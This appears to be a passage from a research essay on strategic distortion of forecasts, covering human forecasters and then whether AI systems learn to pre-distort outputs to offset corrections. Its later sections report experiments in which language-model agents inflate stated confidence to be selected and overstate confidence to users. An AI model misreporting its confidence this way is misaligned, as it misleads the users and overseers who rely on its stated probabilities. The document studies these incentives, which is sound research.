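To detect coarsening, a user has to measure resolution as well as calibration. The Brier score reflects both, so Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that users should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

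The score is hard to interpret without a good benchmark. In the supplier example, the coarsened forecasts score 0.21, which is better than the 0.24 from always reporting 40%. They look worse only when compared with a forecaster that knows roughly what the firm knows and scores close to 0.15. Coarsening can't improve a predictor's expected score under any proper scoring rule. But *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that when two forecasters have different information, their ranking can depend on the rule. The user should then choose a score that reflects her own decision.

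A much weaker second forecaster can also help. Suppose the manager has a simple model that labels each day as risky or safe and is right 80% of the time, whatever the firm reports. Among the days on which the firm reports 50%, deliveries are late on 63% of those labelled risky and 30% of those labelled safe. This difference shows that the firm is reporting 50% on days with different risks. If she stops ordering backups on the days in this group labelled safe, her average cost falls from $1,600 to $1,360, recovering more than half of what the coarsening cost her.

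A statistician can make a similar comparison by using other data about each case to look for differences among cases with the same forecast. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates the "grouping loss", the part of the score caused by giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. In the supplier example, the grouping loss is 0.06, the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.15. The estimate is only a lower bound, because the available data may not reveal every difference.

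The paper also finds substantial grouping loss in image and language models that are already calibrated. A large grouping loss means that better forecasts are possible, but the predictor may have failed to learn how to make them. To show that it withheld information, the user needs evidence of what it knew. If only the predictor has the relevant information, the user has nothing to compare its forecasts with, and even heavy coarsening can look like ordinary uncertainty.

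## Do human forecasters distort reports that they expect to be adjusted?

Researchers can't show that a forecaster distorted a report without knowing what the forecaster believed, and records of real forecasts seldom include that. In most studies, they instead look for patterns of error that an honest forecaster with sound judgment would not produce. Honest people with poor judgment can produce many of the same patterns, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well each study separates distortion from poor judgment.

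### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The committee acts on the forecast, and its action changes inflation. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) model a forecaster in this position who wants only to minimize his squared error.

Let θ be the inflation rate that would follow if the policymaker did nothing. She can't observe θ, so she infers it from the forecast and offsets a fraction x of the gap between θ and her target T:

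inflation = θ − x(θ − T) + random error

The forecaster knows the mean of x, μ, and its variance, τ², but not the value she will choose this time. In the equilibrium that Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu consider plausible, he forecasts T + c(θ − T), where

c = ½ − μ + ½√(1 − 4τ²)

If μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.16, c is 0.3. If the forecaster could predict the policymaker's response exactly, c would be 0.5. Suppose the target is 2% and inflation is heading for 4%. Policy will bring inflation down to 3% on average, but with c at 0.3 the forecaster says 2.6%.

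The forecaster lowers his forecast because the policymaker responds more strongly to a higher number, and the uncertain strength of a larger response makes inflation harder to predict. She knows his habits and treats every 0.3 points above target as a full point of inflationary pressure. A forecast of 2.75% would therefore be right on average, but her unpredictable response would add 1.0 to his expected squared error. A forecast of 2.6% reduces that part to 0.64 and adds 0.16 of squared bias, for a total of 0.80. The newspaper that forecast petrol shortages similarly gave up accuracy for a more predictable outcome.

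The shading doesn't help him, because the policymaker expects it and adjusts for it. If he could commit to the unbiased forecast of 3%, and she read it correctly, his expected squared error would be 0.64. But once she trusted him, he could lower the error further by saying 2.86%, so she would have no reason to trust an unenforceable promise. If τ² is above 0.25, he always wants to shade more than she expects, and no equilibrium of this kind exists.

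Economists often test forecasts by regressing outcomes on them. A slope of 1 and an intercept of zero mean that the forecasts contain no systematic error of this kind. In the example, the slope is 1.67 because inflation averages 1 point above target when the forecast is 0.6 points above it. A statistician would probably conclude that the forecaster is too timid, and would adjust a 2.6% forecast up to 3%.

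That correction fits the old data, but it can fail as soon as the policymaker sees the corrected forecast. If she reads 3% the way she used to read his forecasts, she infers that inflation is heading for 5.3%. She then offsets 1.67 points on average, and inflation comes out at about 2.3%. If she knows about the correction, she can undo it, and it changes nothing. The statistician mistakenly treats the slope as purely a flaw in the forecaster's judgment, when it also reflects how the forecaster expects the policymaker to respond.

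The real forecasts have unstable errors. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examined the staff's predictions of inflation four quarters ahead, using ten-year windows. The average error keeps the same sign for long periods and then switches. In data from 1974 to 2016, the regression slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, dropped temporarily, and returned to near 1 by the end of the 1990s. It was clearly negative by the mid-2000s and indistinguishable from zero for about the last quarter of the period.

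The model can produce such slopes. For example, the slope is −0.22 when μ = 0.98 and τ² = 0.1. However, different choices of μ and τ² can produce almost any slope, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not estimate either from data. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the staff shade their forecasts.

Other economists explain the same record differently. Carlos Capistrán argued in 2008 that the Federal Reserve had changed its view of whether forecasting too high or too low was worse. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan concluded in 2016 that the forecasts had stopped being rational around 2005. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu object that either account can explain any change after the fact unless it specifies what caused the shift. The same objection applies to their own account until someone measures the policymaker's behaviour independently.

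A simpler possible explanation is that the staff start from an assumed path for interest rates, so the forecast will be wrong if the committee departs from that path, even if nobody is acting strategically. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that the staff choose the path with economic conditions in mind and then adjust the figures using their judgment, which may reflect what they know about future policy.

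### Reputation and contests

Forecasters who sell their services have other reasons to distort their forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out two theories in which a forecaster combines public information with a private signal, such as the output of her own model. Suppose public information suggests economic growth of 2%, her model predicts 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%.

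In the reputational theory, the forecaster wants clients to think that her model is good. Once they know the actual growth rate, they compare it with the model's estimate, which they infer from her forecast. If they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that the model's estimate was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they inferred an estimate of 3%. She therefore reports 2.5%, as an honest forecaster would if the model's estimate were 3%.

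Clients who understand this stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium then reveals her model's exact output. In one equilibrium, she reports only whether the output was above or below 2%. If each source of information has a standard deviation of one percentage point, clients interpret "above" as a forecast of 2.56% and "below" as 1.44%. Her forecasts are unbiased, but they convey less information because she wants to seem well informed.

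The result depends on the forecaster knowing no more than her clients about the quality of her model. If she knows the model is good, she has a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed forecasters tend to move further from the public view. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a finding by Owen Lamont that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus, which would make sense if they have learned how good they are.

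The contest theory assumes many forecasters and a prize for the closest forecast. Moving slightly away from 3% hardly reduces the forecaster's chance of being right, but she would share the prize with noticeably fewer rivals. In equilibrium, she gives her own model a weight of 62% and reports 3.24%.

| Forecaster's situation | Weight on her own model | Forecast | Slope of outcomes on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
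| Honest | 50% | 3% | 1 |
| Seeks a reputation among trusting clients | 25% | 2.5% | 2 |
| Competes for a single prize | 62% | 3.24% | 0.81 |

A statistician could correct either distortion with the slope in the last column, but she could not infer the forecaster's motive from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies which found that high forecasts tend to be too high, as the contest theory predicts, but overconfidence would produce the same pattern. A forecaster who overestimates her model's precision (the inverse of its error variance) by 62% will honestly report 3.24%.

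### Strategy or overconfidence?

One way to separate the two motives is to compare how forecasters react to public and private news. A forecaster who wants to stand out should underuse information that her rivals also have. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, looked for this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 people predict US economic data each quarter. The survey is anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev argue that respondents submit the same forecasts they publish elsewhere, so any distortion in the published forecasts also appears in the survey.

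They related each forecaster's error (the outcome minus the forecast) to how much she had just revised her forecast and to how far the previous quarter's average forecast, which everyone could see, had been above her own. For one measure of inflation three quarters ahead, the coefficients were −0.68 on the revision and 0.81 on the gap.

Suppose a forecaster predicted 2% inflation last quarter, when the average forecast was 3%. If she keeps her forecast at 2%, inflation tends to turn out about 0.8 points higher than she predicted. If her forecast matched the average last quarter and she now raises it by a point, inflation tends to turn out about 0.7 points lower than her new forecast. She pays too little attention to the other forecasters and reacts too strongly to the rest of her information. The coefficient on the previous quarter's gap between the average and the individual forecast was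 positive for all 15 variables in the study, and the coefficient on the forecaster's revision was significantly negative for 12.

Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge that an honest forecaster with too much faith in her own model would behave similarly. They therefore ran the same test on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which are for internal use and are not published for five years. Eight of the 11 variables showed neither pattern. The exceptions were consumer prices and two categories of government spending.

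This comparison is suggestive but not decisive. The staff produce a single series of forecasts, so the estimates are imprecise. For the same measure of inflation, the staff's coefficient on the gap was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.37, which is compatible with both zero and the 0.81 found for private forecasters. The coefficients on the revision differ more clearly (0.20 for the staff and −0.68 for private forecasters), but the staff may simply be less overconfident, perhaps because they pool their information. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu also suspect the staff of shading their forecasts for reasons of their own, which would make them a poor benchmark for honest forecasts.

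In their other check, Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters underused one kind of public information, the previous average forecast, more than another, the latest official data. This fits a wish to differ from one another. In the model Gemmi and Valchev estimated, forecasters' true beliefs are 20% to 80% less dispersed than their published forecasts. The average published forecast is also 30% to 100% more precise than the average of their true beliefs, because exaggerated private errors cancel out. The distortion therefore helps people who use the average but hurts those who rely on one forecaster.

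Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, reached a different conclusion from the same survey. In inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020, they also found that individuals revise too much. But the forecasters overreacted to some public information, such as the previous average, and underreacted to other information, such as the unemployment rate and the exchange rate.

Broer and Kohlhas argue that neither strategic theory explains this mixture. In the versions they examine, a forecaster gives too much weight to her private signal but otherwise uses public information efficiently, so public data should not predict her errors. They propose that forecasters overrate their own information and also think it is better than other people's. Such a forecaster may dismiss a published number because she thinks the people behind it are poorly informed. She may also read too much into a change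 in that number because she expects those people to react less to news than they do.

The forecasters' own ranges are direct evidence of overconfidence. Ranges that should have contained actual inflation 95% of the time did so only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. Forecasters inside and outside the financial sector also revised excessively to almost the same degree, with coefficients of −0.377 and −0.379. If competition for clients were the main cause of the excessive revision, one might expect the two groups to differ.

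The two studies reach different conclusions about the previous average partly because they measure it differently. Broer and Kohlhas relate errors to its level, while Gemmi and Valchev use its distance from the forecaster's own earlier number. Gemmi and Valchev object that the level mixes news with what the forecaster already believed. But Broer and Kohlhas also find that people who were above the average tend to forecast too high the next time. Both studies support the view that forecasters stay too close to their own earlier opinions, but they differ on whether forecasters do this on purpose.

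### Impatience on Metaculus

The timing of a reward can distort forecasts even if the score is proper. The website Metaculus awards reputation points when a question is settled. A question such as whether a war will start before a certain date can be settled as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only once that date arrives. A forecaster who prefers to receive points sooner therefore gives more weight to her score in the case where the war starts.

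Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out the effect in a simple case with one early and one late date. Let p be her belief that the event will happen, e the probability that it happens early, and r the extra value she places on an early reward. Her best report is

(p + er) / (1 + er)

This holds for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. The report is above p whenever e and r are positive.

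Hoga and Lehmann compared 202 people's forecasts on 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would win an election, and 798 questions that could be settled early only if the event happened. When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% on the others. The difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two kinds of question.

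The gap may be too large for impatience alone to explain. To turn a belief of 17.1% into a report of 25%, an impatient forecaster would have to value an early reward at least 62% more than a late one, even if every event that happened did so early. Forecasters who generally overestimate how soon things will change would produce the same gap without intending to misreport.

Whatever the cause of the gap, a single correction fitted to both kinds of question would change a 25% forecast to about 20%, which is too low for the fixed-date questions and too high for the others.

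### Uplifts on British public projects

Cost estimates for British public projects are closer to a case where forecasters know the correction in advance. Officials must add an explicit allowance for optimism, known as an uplift. They should base it on their own organization's record, but can use generic percentages if they have none. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* took these percentages from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of overruns in past projects.

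| Type of project | Lower uplift on capital cost | Upper uplift on capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% | 66% |

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), guidance for the Department for Transport, lists two uplifts for each of several types of project: 15% and 32% for roads, 40% and 57% for rail, and 23% and 55% for bridges and tunnels.

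The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* shows how officials apply an uplift. They start with an unusual civil engineering project that should cost £100 million and add 66%, which gives £166 million. They then identify a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. This reduces the uplift from £66 million to £36 million and raises the basic cost to £110 million, for a total of £146 million.

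A sponsor who wants approval for the project can cancel out the uplift if she knows its size. If she wants the appraisers to see £100 million, she submits an estimate of £60 million. If the project then costs £166 million, a later study of overruns would recommend an uplift of about 176%, and the next sponsor would have to submit a still lower figure to get the same result. The same escalation occurred between the department and the finance office when misreporting carried no penalty.

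She could also leave the estimate unchanged and exaggerate the risk she has prevented. If she claims £50 million instead of £30 million, the remaining uplift is £16 million and the total falls from £146 million to £126 million. Reducing the uplift as risks disappear rewards good planning, but it gives reviewers another figure to check.

The term "optimism bias" covers both sincere hope and deliberate underestimation. Only a deliberate underestimator has a reason to respond to an uplift by lowering the next estimate. The percentages from the 2002 study can't show whether estimators do this, because they come from projects that predate the guidance.

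A before-and-after comparison of raw estimates for similar projects could show whether estimators lowered their estimates to offset the uplifts. If they did, overruns measured against the raw estimates should have grown after the guidance took effect, especially for the types of project with the largest uplifts. Comparing types would help rule out a general rise in construction costs, which would increase overruns even where the uplift was small.

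### Who was responding to a correction?

The evidence differs in what the forecasters were responding to, and in what else could explain their behaviour.

| Forecasters | What they may be responding to | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | A policy response of uncertain strength | Errors of judgment, changing preferences or a wrong assumption about interest rates |
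| Professional forecasters | Clients' opinions and competition | Overconfidence |
| Metaculus users | Earlier rewards for some outcomes | Overestimating how soon things change |
| British cost estimators | An uplift of known size | Sincere optimism |

The middle two cases are evidence about how forecasters respond to rewards, not corrections. The Federal Reserve staff face something like a correction, but their record is only consistent with the theory and doesn't establish it. The British estimators face the clearest correction of the four, but the overruns used to set it happened before they could have responded to it, so those overruns can't show whether they did.

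Sah and Loewenstein's experiment with grids of dots is stronger evidence of deliberate distortion, because the researchers had told the advisers the true number and so could measure the exaggeration directly. But those advisers expected a second opinion, not a fixed rule they could invert. None of these studies shows a forecaster with a known belief changing a report by the amount needed to cancel a known correction.

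## Would an AI system learn to pre-distort its outputs?

Unlike a person, an AI system can shade its forecasts to offset a correction without any information about it. Training can leave the system with a habit of reporting 69% for events that are 80% likely, even if nothing in its training data mentions a correction. A model without that habit may still change its answer if it reads in its instructions that a program will rescale it. Mathematics can largely settle whether a given kind of training creates the habit, but experiments are needed to find out how a model responds to such instructions.

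### Where developers measure the loss

Training usually changes a model in small steps that reduce a loss, with the direction of each step set by the loss's slope, or gradient. Suppose developers train a forecasting model on the Brier score of its raw report r, and somebody else later applies a correction g. For an event with outcome y, coded 0 or 1, the gradient with respect to r is 2(r − y). Averaged over events with probability p, it is 2(r − p), which is zero only when r equals p. The gradient doesn't depend on g, so training does not push the model to allow for the correction.

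If the developers measure the loss on the corrected forecast, the gradient becomes

2(g(r) − y) · g′(r)

where g′(r) is the slope of the correction, or how much the corrected forecast moves when the report moves slightly. Take Platt scaling with factor √3 and events that are 80% likely. A report of 80% becomes 91.7%, and the slope there is about 0.82. The average gradient is 2 × 0.117 × 0.82, or 0.19. It is positive, so each training step lowers the report until it reaches 69%, the inverse report. The model needs no concept of a correction for this to happen.

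Training makes such a model's corrected forecast match the outcomes, whereas a predictor that pre-distorts deliberately makes the corrected forecast match its own belief, which may be wrong. The table compares the two approaches for a calibrated model and for a hedging model whose 70% events happen 81% of the time, both followed by Platt scaling with factor √3.

| Set-up | Calibrated model reports | User sees | Hedging model reports | User sees |
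|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adaptation | 70% | 81% | 70% | 81% |
| Training on the raw report | 70% | 81% | 81% | 93% |
| Training on the corrected forecast | 62% | 70% | 70% | 81% |
| Deliberate matching of belief | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |

Training on the corrected forecast gives the user the right number in both cases, and the hedging model keeps hedging because the correction already compensates for it. Training on the raw report stops the hedging, but the old correction then overshoots until someone refits it.

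A model trained on gradients passed through the correction can learn to pre-distort only where the correction has a nonzero slope. Rounding to the nearest 10% has zero slope almost everywhere, so this kind of training can't teach a model anything about it. Platt scaling flattens near the ends of the probability scale. The gradient at an honest report is about 160 times weaker for events that are 99% likely than for those that are 80% likely, so a model would learn to pre-distort its confident forecasts much more slowly.

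Published forecasting systems mostly apply the correction to a finished model. Alur and colleagues rescaled forecasts that came largely from OpenAI's o3, which had not been trained on the rescaled numbers. The system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* keeps refitting its correction to newly settled questions, but the language models that supply the forecasts stay fixed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* trains a second language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning, but leaves GPT-5.1 unchanged. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, or by only 2.7% when the second model saw the numbers without the reasoning. If developers also trained GPT-5.1 on the revised forecast, they would put pressure on its written reasoning as well as its numbers, because both would affect that forecast.

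### Which number gets the credit

A system trained by reinforcement learning can adapt to the correction without having a formula for it, because it tries different outputs and comes to favour those that earn more reward. If a program changes an output before it is rewarded, what the system learns depends on whether the learning rule credits the reward to the original output or the changed one.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses this problem for agents in general, such as a robot whose software restricts its movements. Its theorem is about learning rules, but it applies directly to reports. Suppose a model can report only multiples of 10%, a program adds 10 percentage points to each report, and the event has an 80% chance.

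| Number the model emits | Number after correction | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.20 |

If the learning rule assigns each loss to the number the model emitted, 70% has the lowest loss, so the model learns to output 70% and the user sees 80%. If the rule assigns the loss to the corrected number instead, 80% has the lowest loss. The model then learns to output 80%, which the correction program changes to 90%. The rule assigns the resulting loss of 0.17 to 90%, so the model never learns that its output of 80% caused it.

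Langlois and Everitt show that methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to the modification. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, ignores the modification if it updates the value of the action that was executed. So does virtual Sarsa, a version of the algorithm Sarsa. Their proofs assume that these values are stored in a table and that every action keeps occurring in every situation. In a second version of Sarsa, the agent ignores the modification of its current action but allows for modifications of later ones. A forecaster that learned this way would not distort its current report, though it might prefer to move on to questions where the correction did less harm.

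Whether a system learns to pre-distort its outputs depends on what the developers record. Langlois and Everitt point out that a Q-learning agent that observes its action before the modification treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to allow for it. For a forecaster, the outcome may depend on whether the training log stores the raw report or the corrected one.

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Here, the output is the number the model gives before correction. If the reward is based on the corrected forecast, the model should therefore drift toward the inverse report, provided it tries enough different numbers to find it.

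Developers can create the same pressure by accident when they choose between finished versions of a model. Suppose one version is calibrated and the other hedges, reporting 69% for events that are 80% likely. On those events, their raw Brier scores are 0.160 and 0.172, so the calibrated version does better. After Platt scaling with factor √3, the scores are 0.174 and 0.160, so a team that picks the version with the best final score will pick the hedging one, even if it trained both versions on raw reports. This selection is a small-scale search for the highest total reward, and methods of that kind adapt to the correction.

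### Rewards from a user's decision

A company may care less about the forecast than about what somebody does with it, and might reward the model according to how much money the purchasing manager saves. In the original supplier example, she orders only if the corrected forecast is above 75%, so she should wait when a late delivery is 70% likely. But if the model honestly reports 70%, the correction with factor √3 raises the forecast above her threshold and she orders. Any report below about 65% makes her wait, and all such reports earn the same reward.

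The model therefore learns only which side of a threshold its number should be on, and the number can be anywhere between 0% and 65%. A reward based on many users constrains the number more. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their average loss increases with the Brier score of the corrected forecast, and the reward again favours the inverse report.

A user's own judgment can also act as the correction. Suppose she starts at 50% and always moves two-thirds of the way toward the advice. Advice of 70% takes her to about 63%, and she reaches 70% only if the advice is 80%. A model rewarded for the accuracy of her final estimate would learn to overstate its confidence.

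Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately produced this kind of overstatement in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants answered yes-or-no questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They placed a marker on a scale to show their answer and confidence, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move the marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time.

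In the first round of data, participants changed their answers after only about half of the advice. Advice raised their accuracy on the paintings from 63.7% to 75.5%, and final accuracy on the four tasks ranged from 73.6% to 77.1%. They would have done better by always adopting the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a new way to display the advice's confidence. Their transformation multiplies the log odds by one constant and moves them further from zero by another, so it never changes which answer the advice favours. If both constants are 1, for example, 60% appears as 80%, and no confidence is shown below 73%. New participants gave better final answers when they saw the more confident advice, even though the original advice was roughly calibrated.

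The AI in this experiment had no incentive and learned nothing, because the researchers changed its reported confidence themselves. A system trained on the users' final answers, however, would face pressure to change it in the same direction. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use. A user who takes 80% at face value ends up more confident than she should be, and the same advice can't be right both for her and for users who don't take it at face value.

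Later work adjusts more through the choice of advice. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) train an adviser to minimize the expected loss from the person's final decision. They estimate how likely an expert is to accept advice that contradicts her, given her confidence and the adviser's. They also account for the time she spends on the disagreement, and the adviser gives no advice when the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

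Suppose a radiologist's first judgment on a scan has a 40% chance of being right, and the contrary advice has a 60% chance. If she accepts such advice half the time, her chance of error falls from 60% to 50%. If she accepts it one time in ten, it falls only to 58%, which may not be worth the interruption. In simulations using real data and models of human behaviour, advisers of this kind added more value than ordinary ones and avoided making experts worse.

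The adviser's stated confidence is still supposed to be the chance that its advice is correct. Training changes which cases the adviser becomes good at and when it gives advice. An auditor could find every stated confidence accurate and still misjudge the adviser's general ability, because the advice covers a selected set of cases. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, by contrast, the adviser shifts the number it reports to offset a rival's answer.

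### Retraining and refitting at the same time

Once a forecasting system is in use, its developers may retrain the model and a statistician may refit the correction. If they take turns, and the developers train on the corrected forecast, the process settles after one retraining. The model learns to offset whatever correction is in place, so the statistician finds nothing to change.

If the developers and the statistician update at the same time, users can get inaccurate forecasts even though both sides want accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model reports 80%, and the company has mistakenly introduced the factor √3. The developers train the model to offset the factor, so it now reports 69%. At the same time, the statistician sees that the earlier reports needed no correction and removes the factor, so users see 69%. In the next round, the developers train the model for no correction, and it returns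 to 80%. But the statistician sees that events reported at 69% happened 80% of the time and restores the factor, so users see 92%. The forecasts alternate between underconfident and overconfident as long as each side adapts fully to the other's previous version. The swings shrink if each side adjusts only part of the way.

A more far-sighted model could use its reports to influence the next refit. Ordinary training gives it little reason to, because each forecast is scored separately. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction without considering its effect on the others. They think many training procedures could well produce myopia by default, but that nobody knows how to guarantee it or make it more likely. Developers would weaken myopia if they chose between models by their total score over a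 year with several refits, because that score includes the effect of early reports on later corrections.

### A correction that did not carry over

Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging they observed comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This is a simpler explanation than the model expecting somebody to extremize its forecasts, though that could produce similar hedging. In one printed example, o3 forecasts whether an index of corporate bonds will rise within a month. It starts at 62%, lists several things that could go wrong, and settles on 60%. Its reasoning includes interest rates and thin summer trading, but nothing about what will happen to the forecast afterwards.

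If hedging comes from training and not from a response to the correction, its size should vary with the model and the questions, so one fixed factor shouldn't suit every system. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, published in November 2026, reports the clearest example. The factor √3 had improved the forecasts of Alur and colleagues' system, but it worsened the Brier score of GPT-5.1's forecasts for 1,587 newer questions by 1.7%.

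The correction also raised one measure of inconsistency by 61%. The researchers had GPT-5.1 forecast each event and its opposite, then measured the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. Platt scaling with a single factor treats an event and its opposite alike, so a pair that adds up to 100% still does after correction. If the pair doesn't add up to 100%, the correction widens the gap near the middle of the scale and narrows it near the ends. For example, 60% and 50% become 66.9% and 50%, which raises the total from 110% to 117%, while 95% and 10% become 99.4% and 2.2%, which lowers the total from 105% to 101.6%. The 61% increase suggests that the largest disagreements were mostly between forecasts near the middle.

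For questions with several possible answers, the same measure fell by 4.9%, but this is weak evidence in favour of the factor. Forecasts of 40%, 30% and 30% add up to 100%, as they should, but the correction turns them into 33%, 19% and 19%, which add up to 71%. Three forecasts of 40% each add up to 120%, and the correction brings the total to almost exactly 100%. The measure can therefore improve because the original forecasts add up to too much, whether or not each of them was too timid.

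None of this shows that GPT-5.1 was acting strategically. The researchers applied the factor to forecasts they already had, so the raw reports were identical with and without the correction. The model was told that its estimate would be judged by its accuracy, with the Brier score as an example, and wasn't told about any later scaling. It was also warned that the evaluation penalized overconfidence, which would tend to encourage hedging if it had any effect. The simplest explanation is that the factor corrected for more hedging than these forecasts contained. Evidence of strategy would require the model to report differently when told about the correction.

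Models also appeared to differ in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared language models' forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave cautious forecasts that stayed fairly close to market prices. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave higher probabilities than the market when the market was around 50% to 60%, but tended to avoid very high ones. A single correction factor above 1 would reduce the second tendency but worsen the first. The comparison may exaggerate the models' caution because it covered only outcomes that happened, which makes a less informed forecaster look too cautious.

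A correction may also need to make forecasts less confident. *Change My View?* (2026) asked models to predict whether someone in an online debate would award a "delta", which marks a comment that changed their mind. Llama 3.1 70B had a Brier score of 0.312, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. It was too confident, so a factor above 1 would probably have worsened its score. Scaling fitted to a small amount of data from the same task lowered the score to 0.238, still slightly worse than the study's reference forecast.

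There is often little data on a new kind of question, so the system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* combines weights fitted to all past questions with weights fitted to questions from the same source. The two sets have equal influence after 50 settled questions from a source, and the source's own weights have 90% of the influence after 450. This protects against using a general correction that doesn't fit the source. It also makes the correction harder for any predictor to offset, because the correction keeps changing.

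### When a model reads that somebody will adjust its answer

Training on raw reports gives a model no pressure to pre-distort, but it doesn't determine what the model will do when it learns that its outputs will be corrected. Rubi and Johannes make a related point about predictions that influence the world. When several policies give the same answers on all the training data, the data can't show which one the model has learned. For example, a model may have learned to report its estimate or to report whatever number will make the final forecast accurate, and these policies give the same answers unless the reports are corrected afterward.

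A language model can learn about corrections from developer instructions that describe the whole forecasting system, or from a description it finds while searching the web. Its training data may also include recent research reporting that forecasting teams commonly multiply the log odds by √3.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a language model changes its forecast when told that a program will discount or rescale it. In the closest studies, researchers tell models about a payoff instead.

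In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. In each round, the model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to choose that number. The instructions gave the model the highest payoff if the receiver's choice exceeded the number by a stated bias, which ranged from 0 to 0.12. The study recorded 39,569 messages.

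The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias. With no bias they reported the number exactly, and with a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who learns this pattern can subtract the bias to recover the true number, as the researchers' decoding program in effect did. The models then gained nothing by exaggerating. Whether the instructions emphasized honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff made little difference.

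These results show that language models can shift a number by a precise amount when a payoff rewards it, but they don't show models pre-distorting their outputs to offset a correction. The models behaved as if the receiver would take the number literally, perhaps because nobody told them otherwise. A model that expected the receiver to subtract the bias would have added more than the bias, as the department did when the finance office began to discount its cost forecasts.

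Some models could reason further when the instructions stated how many intervals the equilibrium has. With that information, the newer reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models almost never did. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages.

The first analysis missed this because the decoding program was written for plain numbers. It read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made it look as if GPT-5.5 was revealing very little. A correction fitted to one style of report can fail in the same way when new instructions change the style.

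Other experiments gave models a reason to inflate their stated confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six AI agents in which a coordinator used the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. They first fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to state its confidence again under different payoffs. One group of requests mentioned no payoff, which shows how much stated confidence changes when an agent is simply asked again.

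Compared with those neutral requests, agents that benefited only from selection raised their confidence by an average of 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.6 to 24.9). Of the agents that could move into the top two by exaggerating, 95.8% did so. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the average increase to 7.0 points, but 51.6% still exaggerated enough to move into the top two. A proper score wasn't enough because the gain from selection can exceed the penalty for a small exaggeration. If selection is worth 0.01 and the Brier score has a weight of 1, reporting a probability that is d too high adds d² to the expected penalty, so any increase of less than 10 percentage points that secures selection is worth making.

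The agents may also have exaggerated too little to maximize their reward, because they had to work out the payoffs themselves. In another test with the same kind of payoff, a tool showed them the expected reward for every permitted report, and 75.3% crossed the line. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that when a model calculates its rewards imperfectly, it can look more honest than its incentives would make it.

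*The Confidence Game* (2026) tells a language model its true chance of solving each task, so the model's belief does not have to be measured. The model then signals high or low confidence to a user, who decides whether to delegate. It signalled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low, and on 71.6% of them in conditions where theory predicts that it should always do so. When the model calculated different payoffs for the two signals, it chose the one with the higher payoff 95.2% of the time, so its departures from theory came mostly from how it estimated the payoffs.

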